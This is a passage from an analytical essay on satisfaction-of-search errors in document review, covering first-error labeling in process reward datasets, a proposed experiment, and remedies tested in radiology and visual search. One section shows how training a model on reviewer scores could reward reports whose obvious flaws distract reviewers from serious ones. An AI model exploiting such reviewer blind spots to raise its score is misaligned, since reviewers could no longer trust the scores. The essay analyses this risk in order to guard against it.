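Two later papers, *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025) and *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), give another reason for using first-error labels, which is that it is hard to say what makes a later step correct. If step 2 gives 110 instead of 100, step 3 may double it correctly and still get the wrong total. In ProcessBench, a test of how well models find errors, models also only have to find the first wrong step, according to *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026).

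Other datasets do label the later steps, but by different rules. In *AutoPRM* (2024), every step after the first significant error counts as wrong. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) labels each step by whether the whole solution up to that point is correct, so every step after an error is also labeled wrong. In *Beyond the First Error* (2025), a later step is wrong if it builds on the mistake and right if it corrects the mistake or makes a fresh, error-free start. *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (2025) uses several criteria, including whether the step is valid on its own.

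The table applies these rules to an invented dose calculation. Step 2 contains a small arithmetic error, which is corrected in step 4, and step 5 contains the same kind of unit error as page 21 of the AI-written report.

| Step | Stop at the first error | Everything afterwards is wrong | Corrections count as right | Each step on its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The child weighs 20 kilograms. | Right | Right | Right | Right |
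| 2. At 5 micrograms per kilogram, a dose is 110 micrograms. | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| 3. Two doses a day make 220 micrograms. | No label | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| 4. In fact a dose is 100 micrograms, so two make 200. | No label | Wrong | Right | Right |
| 5. The daily total is therefore 200 milligrams. | No label | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |

Stopping at the first error leaves the unit error unlabeled. Marking every later step as wrong covers it, but also marks the correction in step 4 as wrong, so a model can't learn from these labels that step 5 contains a new mistake. The rules in the last two columns distinguish the unit error from the correction, but they require someone to judge every step.

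Most errors in a long report don't depend on each other. A dose on page 21 can be wrong whatever the date on page 3, and a reviewer can judge it without the difficulty that arises in a chain of calculations. The best reason for stopping at the first error therefore mostly disappears, and stopping there misses many more errors. The checker that Bianchi and colleagues used flagged about 11,650 mistakes in 2,500 papers. Marking only the first mistake in each paper would have recorded 2,481 of them, or 21%, selected by position rather than severity.

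An annotator who follows this rule hasn't overlooked anything, so the missing labels are not subsequent search misses, but they could have a similar result. If developers trained a document checker on first-error labels, it might highlight the wrong date and nothing on page 21, and a reviewer could easily assume page 21 has no errors. If the developers also treated unlabeled passages as correct, they would train the checker to accept the wrong dose.

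A cap on the number of errors is a milder version of the same rule. Suppose people scoring a translation may mark at most five errors in a passage. The cap does little harm if they must choose the five worst, but it could do a lot of harm if they mark the first five they notice.

### When the worse document gets the better score

Developers can turn reviewers' findings into a score and train an AI model to write documents that score well. If finding an obvious flaw makes a reviewer miss a serious one, the worse document could score higher.

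Suppose reviewers deduct one point for an obvious flaw they find and five points for a serious one. When the unit error is the only error in the report, 40% of reviewers catch it, so the average deduction is 0.40 × 5 = 2 points. Now suppose the report also has a wrong date, which every reviewer finds. (All these numbers are invented.)

| Reviewers who catch the unit error when the date is also wrong | Average deduction with both errors | Average deduction with only the unit error |
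|---|---|---|
| 40% (no effect) | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| 30% | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| 20% | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 10% | 1.5 | 2.0 |

The wrong date lowers the report's score by one point, but every percentage point by which it reduces detection of the unit error raises the score by 0.05 points on average. If it reduces detection by more than 20 percentage points, the report with both errors scores better on average than the report with only the unit error.

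Neither group in the forest experiment showed a drop of more than 20 percentage points. But that threshold equals the deduction for the obvious flaw divided by the deduction for the serious one. If the deduction for a serious flaw were ten points instead of five, a drop of more than ten percentage points would be enough, and if it were 25 points, a drop of more than four would be enough. Increasing the penalty for serious flaws, which seems like a sensible precaution, therefore makes this reversal more likely.

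Smaller drops in detection also distort the score. If the wrong date lowers detection of the unit error by ten percentage points, adding the date increases the average deduction by only half a point instead of one. Training then penalizes the wrong date half as much. It reinforces whatever scores well, whether or not the model intends to distract anyone.

First-error labeling could reverse the scores even if finding the wrong date had no effect on the reviewer's attention. A reviewer who has to stop at the wrong date deducts one point. The report with the correct date is better but loses two points on average.

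In a single comparison, ordinary misses matter more than any of this. If one reviewer scores each report and the wrong date has no effect on detection, the report with both errors still gets the better score 24% of the time, because the unit error has a 40% chance of being caught in the better report and a 60% chance of being missed in the worse one. If the wrong date lowers detection by ten points, this rises only to 28%. Over thousands of comparisons, chance differences in what reviewers catch average out, but the effect of the drop remains.

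### The missing experiment

The experiment should use three otherwise identical copies of one long report, one with the wrong date, one with the unit error, and one with both. Researchers would assign reviewers to the copies at random, ask them to list every error they find, with no limit on the number, and score the two planted errors separately for every reviewer.

The report needs to be as free of other errors as possible, which is hard to achieve. When Fox and colleagues compared 98 clinician-written notes with transcripts of the consultations, every note had at least one material discrepancy, and the two collections averaged 7.1 and 10.7 per note. Leftover errors would be the same in every copy, so they wouldn't favor one copy over another. But a reviewer whose copy has the right date might find one before she reaches page 21, and then both groups would have already found an error by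 that page.

The planted errors need checking as well. Fox and colleagues tried 126 times to remove every trace of a fact from a note, and a panel of AI models approved only 71 of the results. Most of the others failed because the fact was still stated somewhere else or the note no longer read naturally. If an appendix to the report still gives the dose in micrograms, a reviewer could catch the error on page 21 by comparing that page with the appendix.

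The report should also be complex enough that a short list of checks won't catch every error. In Lijo's test of an AI reviewer, nine lookups were enough to catch every planted error, so the test couldn't show whether finding one error makes a reviewer miss another.

Software would record how long each page was on the screen and how long the reviewer spent writing comments. The main comparison would be of time spent on pages 4 to 30, excluding time spent writing comments, as in the forest experiment. If reviewers whose copy contains the wrong date spend less time on these pages and miss the unit error more often, early termination is a likely cause. If they spend just as long but still miss it more often, something else about how they read must have changed. The copy with only the wrong date would show how long reviewers keep reading after finding it when no serious error remains, and how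 often they wrongly flag a correct dose.

The forest experiment is a useful starting point for choosing the number of reviewers. Hollingworth and colleagues found an effect size of 0.46 in a pilot study and calculated that 40 people would give an 80% chance of detecting an effect that large. But an effect size depends on how precisely the experiment measures each person, and in the main experiment each person searched 12 scenes with only a hard face and 12 with both. If each person had searched only one scene of each kind, a rough calculation suggests that the same ten-point drop would have an effect size of only about 0.15, and the experiment would have needed about 370 people.

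The next table gives similar estimates for reports. It assumes that the wrong date lowers detection of the unit error from 40% to 30%, that reading a report takes an hour, and that each reviewer reads as many reports with only the unit error as with both errors, never reading the same report twice.

| Reports of each kind per reviewer | Reviewers needed | Reading time per reviewer |
|---|---|---|
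| 1 | 350 | 2 hours |
| 2 | 180 | 4 hours |
| 4 | 90 | 8 hours |
| 12 | 30 | 24 hours |

Every row requires about 700 hours of reading, not counting the copies with only the wrong date. The estimates assume that the wrong date affects all reviewers equally. If it doesn't, the rows with few reviewers would need more people than shown. I'd favor two to four reports of each kind per reviewer. Several reports would make the result depend less on one particular pair of errors, but someone who reads 24 would soon learn to expect planted mistakes.

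Researchers could test the reports on AI reviewers first. Litvak's best system cost about 30 cents a paper, so 700 reviews at that price would cost about $210. The trial would help show whether the planted errors were far too easy or too hard, and whether AI reviewers miss the unit error more often when the date is also wrong, though not whether people do the same.

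## Remedies that have been tested

Radiologists and psychologists have tried several remedies, although nearly all of the tests described here used images or screens of letters. In the original example, eliminating the effect entirely would prevent only about ten of the 70 misses. A remedy that makes unit errors easier to catch could therefore prevent more misses, even if it does nothing about the effect.

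### Checklists

A checklist might prevent early termination, because the reviewer hasn't finished until she has answered every item. It might also counter perceptual set by making her look for errors unlike the one she just found. The idea came from the think-aloud experiment by Berbaum and colleagues, who suspected that the radiologists had been following an informal checklist as they talked.

Berbaum, Franken and colleagues (2006), in *Can a Checklist Reduce SOS Errors in Chest Radiography?*, gave a written checklist to 20 radiologists reading the same chest X-rays. The nodule no longer reduced accuracy, but accuracy was fairly low throughout. The area under the ROC curve was 0.68, compared with 0.75 for the radiologists who had thought aloud (P < .001).

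This shows that the checklist was worse than thinking aloud, but not necessarily worse than ordinary reading. In the later experiment with computer-marked nodules, which also used 57 chest X-rays, readers without a checklist scored 0.68 when there was no nodule. The checklist may have done little harm, but 18 of the 20 radiologists found it tedious and time-consuming, according to AuntMinnie's *A checklist*. The half who said they would consider using one were less accurate than the rest (0.64 against 0.71), and the nodule affected them more. This may be why the researchers also concluded that a checklist "fails to prevent" the effect, even though they found no such effect on average.

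The radiologists had to look away from the image to use the written checklist, so Berbaum, Krupinski and colleagues tested a spoken one with 20 radiologists and 64 chest X-rays in *The Influence of a Vocalized Checklist on Detection of Multiple Abnormalities* (2016). Adding a nodule to an X-ray still made the radiologists much more reluctant to report other abnormalities (P < .001), as in the 2015 study. The researchers thought the checklist could help students organize a search but would not prevent subsequent search misses.

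In their 2021 review, Adamo and colleagues write that checklists "did affect SSM error rates". They almost certainly meant "did not affect", because the same sentence contrasts this result with a benefit of checklists in other searches.

That other benefit was fewer ordinary misses. In *Visual search errors are persistent in a laboratory analog* (2020), Nartker, Alaoui-Soce and Wolfe asked people to memorize three particular pictures and three categories, such as animals, and then look for any of them among up to 12 objects. The categories stood in for abnormalities that a radiologist should report but isn't mainly looking for. The researchers tried three remedies in separate experiments.

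| Remedy | Category targets that people missed |
|---|---|
| Occasional reminders, with a category target clearly marked | About 30%, the same as without reminders |
| One question about the pictures, then one about the categories | 35% |
| A yes-or-no answer for each of the six targets | 18% |

People took only about a second to answer the second question, so asking it did not make them search again properly. A reviewer asked whether a report contains minor errors, and then whether it contains serious ones, might also answer the second question from memory.

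The full checklist worked better, but each search took about 8.5 seconds, compared with roughly three for the two questions. Part of the improvement may have come from the displays, because category targets appeared in 18% of the checklist displays and 10% of the others, and people miss fewer targets when targets are more common. The checklist doesn't seem to have eliminated subsequent search misses. People missed 1.3% of the particular pictures when a display held one of them, but 4.5% when it held two (p < .001).

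A checklist for the AI-written report should include whether each dose matches its source, since a reviewer could answer "Is the report accurate?" without looking at anything again. Checking 12 doses at a minute each would add 12 minutes. The code review experiment offers some support for this approach in written material, because a comment about one null value helped developers find another.

### Marking everything that could be wrong

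A checklist doesn't help if the reviewer never looks at the dose. Li, Hulleman and Wolfe (2024), in *Errors in visual search*, tried three ways of guiding people's eyes as they looked for a T among Ls on a mottled background. Neither a dot that jumped around the screen nor a frame that moved across it made a difference. Yellow boxes around every letter reduced misses but slowed people down by about 0.4 seconds when there was a T and 1.2 seconds when there was none.

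Li, Wolfe and Hulleman (2025), in *Errors in visual search*, then tested the boxes while tracking people's eyes. The boxes reduced misses only for the faintest Ts, mainly by getting people to look at places they would otherwise have skipped. When people still missed a faint T, they had usually looked at it without recognizing it. The boxes did not significantly slow the search in one of the two experiments, but in the other they slowed the search for clearer Ts without making people better at finding them.

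No display held more than one T, so these experiments can't show whether boxes prevent subsequent search misses. They do suggest that software could box every dose, date and total in the report. This would avoid one of the problems with machine marks, because a reviewer could not take a missing box as a sign that a dose was right. But a long report may contain hundreds of numbers, and she would soon learn to ignore so many boxes.

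Boxes would help a reviewer who skips the dose more than one who reads "mg" and believes it. The second reviewer needs the error to be easier to recognize. *Identifying and reducing satisfaction of search errors* (Mitroff, Clark and Cain, 2010), an unpublished conference paper, reported that the effect disappeared when people could not confuse targets with other items. Printing the dose from the source beside the dose in the report might help in a similar way. The reviewer would only have to notice that one is in milligrams and the other in micrograms, although someone would first have to find the source.

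### Removing the first find and looking again

If an error keeps occupying the reviewer's attention after she has found it, removing it should help her find the next one. Cain and Mitroff (2013) tested this with letters in *Memory for found targets interferes with subsequent performance in multiple-target visual search*. People found more second targets when clicking on the first made it disappear or change to a color that stood out from everything else. Replacing it with an ordinary non-target did not help. The researchers concluded that the memory of a found target does more harm than the sight of it.

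This is a slight problem for document review, because correcting a wrong date puts a right date in the same place, which resembles the replacement that did not help. Coloring errors the reviewer has already handled may be closer to what worked.

In 2014, Cain and colleagues found that removing each target when people clicked on it reduced the subsequent search miss effect but did not eliminate it. They showed the rest of the display again either after a half-second pause or after three to five other searches.

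| When the display came back | Participants | Faint Ts found when alone | Faint Ts found after a dark T |
|---|---|---|---|
| After half a second | 12 people at a university | 59.6% | 50.4% |
| After three to five other searches | 58 people at a university | 61.2% | 61.4% |
| After three to five other searches | 29 airport security officers | 60.5% | 63.4% |

The last column counts only displays on which people found the dark T first, so it has the bias described earlier. That bias probably explains less than half of the nine-point gap in the first row. It can't explain the other two rows, because it would make the last figure too low. Extra searching time is not a good explanation either, since people also got a full new search after the half-second pause.

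The comparison has a weakness, however, because the half-second version used a plain white background, while most of the delayed versions had photographs behind the letters. In the one delayed experiment with a plain background, 12 people found 66.3% of faint Ts that appeared alone and 61.3% of those that remained after they had found a dark one. That five-point drop could easily be chance, but it could also mean that some of the effect remained. Testing both delays with the same photographs would show whether the delay caused the difference.

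In one experiment, people searched some displays again. They found the faint T about as often after a dark one (62.1%) as when it was alone (62.4%), even though they might have been expected to hurry through the repeats. Colored borders marked the repeats, and fewer than half still contained a T, compared with two-thirds of new displays.

To apply this remedy to a document, a reviewer would correct the wrong date, work on something else, and then read the report again. The gap in the letter experiments was probably about half a minute, and a report might need a much longer one. Cain and colleagues advise testing the method in each new setting, partly because real material is easier to remember than letters. A reviewer who remembers that page 21 was fine may not reread it carefully.

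Showing a display again after every find doubled the average number of searches, assuming that people made no mistakes. If a report takes an hour to read and the reviewer finds five errors, rereading it after every find would take six hours in total. A single fresh pass after correcting all the errors from the first reading is more practical, but it isn't quite what the experiments tested.

### Telling reviewers what to expect

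People search for longer when they expect to find something, so changing the instructions is an obvious and easy remedy for stopping too early. *Great expectations* describes a test in which 84 students searched displays that always held one or two Ts. The experimenters told 39 students that each display would have "0, 1, or 2 targets" and the other 45 that it would have "1 or 2 targets".

| | "0, 1, or 2 targets" | "1 or 2 targets" |
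|---|---|---|
| Faint Ts found when alone | 70.3% | 82.6% |
| Search time when people missed a lone faint T | 9.4 seconds | 13.7 seconds |
| False alarms in displays with a lone faint T | 3.2% | 5.8% |
| Faint Ts found when there was also a dark T | 64.9% | 64.9% |

The difference in wording made people much better at finding a faint T on its own, and the benefit lasted through nearly 300 searches without feedback. It also made them slower and led to more false alarms. The experimenters tested one group after the other rather than assigning students at random, so the groups may have differed slightly in other ways.

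It made no difference when there was also a dark T, probably because the two instructions differed only in whether a display could be empty. Once students had found a T, both groups knew there might be one more.

Telling a reviewer that a report contains at least one error could fail in the same way. She might read carefully until she found a wrong date, then stop because she had found the error she was told to expect. It would be better to tell her before she starts what finding one error implies about the rest of the report, such as that past reports with a wrong date usually had other errors too, if that is true. This experiment did not test such an instruction, but Stothart and Brockmole found that people who expected a second target kept searching for longer, which gives some reason to try it.

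### Another look and another reader

The usual remedy for a missed error is to have someone look again. Whether this works depends on whether people miss errors at random or miss the same ones each time. Li and colleagues tested this in 2024 by showing people every display twice, mixed in with hundreds of others. Someone who misses 10% of targets at random should miss only 1% of all targets both times (0.10 × 0.10), while someone who always misses the same 10% should miss 10% both times.

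When the letters were white on plain gray, the misses were almost entirely random. When the letters varied in contrast on a mottled background, people missed some targets, mostly the faintest ones, both times they searched. Boxes around the letters reduced mainly these repeated misses.

The next table applies the same reasoning to unit errors. In each row, the reviewer catches 40% of them in one reading, but the rows differ in how many she would miss no matter how many times she reread.

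| Unit errors she would always miss | Caught in one reading | Caught in two | Caught in three |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 64% | 78% |
| 40% | 40% | 53% | 58% |
| 60% | 40% | 40% | 40% |

The "mg" on page 21 is printed as clearly as the white letters, but that does not put it in the first row. A reviewer who doesn't know the drug won't find the error by rereading the page, but a pharmacist might see it at once. A second reader is therefore most useful when she knows things the first reader doesn't.

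Some errors get past every reader. In Litvak's test, for example, all the AI reviewers missed the same few omissions. Adding more readers of the same kind does little to catch such errors. Finding them takes a different kind of check, such as comparing the report with its sources. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, the same person looked twice, so the results don't show how often two people miss the same target.

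Another advantage of a second reader is that she can start with a corrected copy and no finds of her own. In the original example, a reviewer has a 30% chance of catching the unit error when the date is wrong and a 40% chance when it is right. If two reviewers both read the copy with the wrong date, and their misses are independent, at least one catches the unit error 51% of the time (1 − 0.70 × 0.70). If the second reads a copy with the date corrected, this rises to 58% (1 − 0.70 × 0.60). The second reading adds 21 percentage points, and correcting the date adds only seven more.

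These figures are optimistic because some unit errors are hard for everyone. The second reading also takes another hour and adds false alarms. If each reviewer has a 10% chance of wrongly flagging a correct unit, the chance that at least one does is 19%.

### A procedure for the example report

In the list below, "images" includes screens of letters, and "untested" means no experiment described here tried the step. If the reviewer has time for only one step besides reading the report, the third is probably the best choice, because comparing a dose with its source can reveal an error she would not notice by reading.

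1. Before the reviewer starts, software boxes every dose, date and total, whether or not it looks wrong. Tested on images, with one target at a time.
2. She reads to the last page. When she finds the wrong date, she writes down the error and any question it raises about the timeline, so that she can stop thinking about it. Untested.
3. She compares every dose with its source and records a yes or no for each. Tested on images, where a full checklist reduced ordinary misses but checklists did not reliably prevent subsequent search misses.
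4. She looks for more errors of each kind she has found. Tested on text, but only on program code, and with a comment from another reviewer as the prompt.
5. She corrects the errors, works on something else, and reads the corrected report from the beginning. Tested on images, with a much shorter gap and a new search after every find.
6. Someone who knows the drug reads the corrected report without seeing her comments. Untested with a second person, although tests on images show that another look by the same person can recover random misses.
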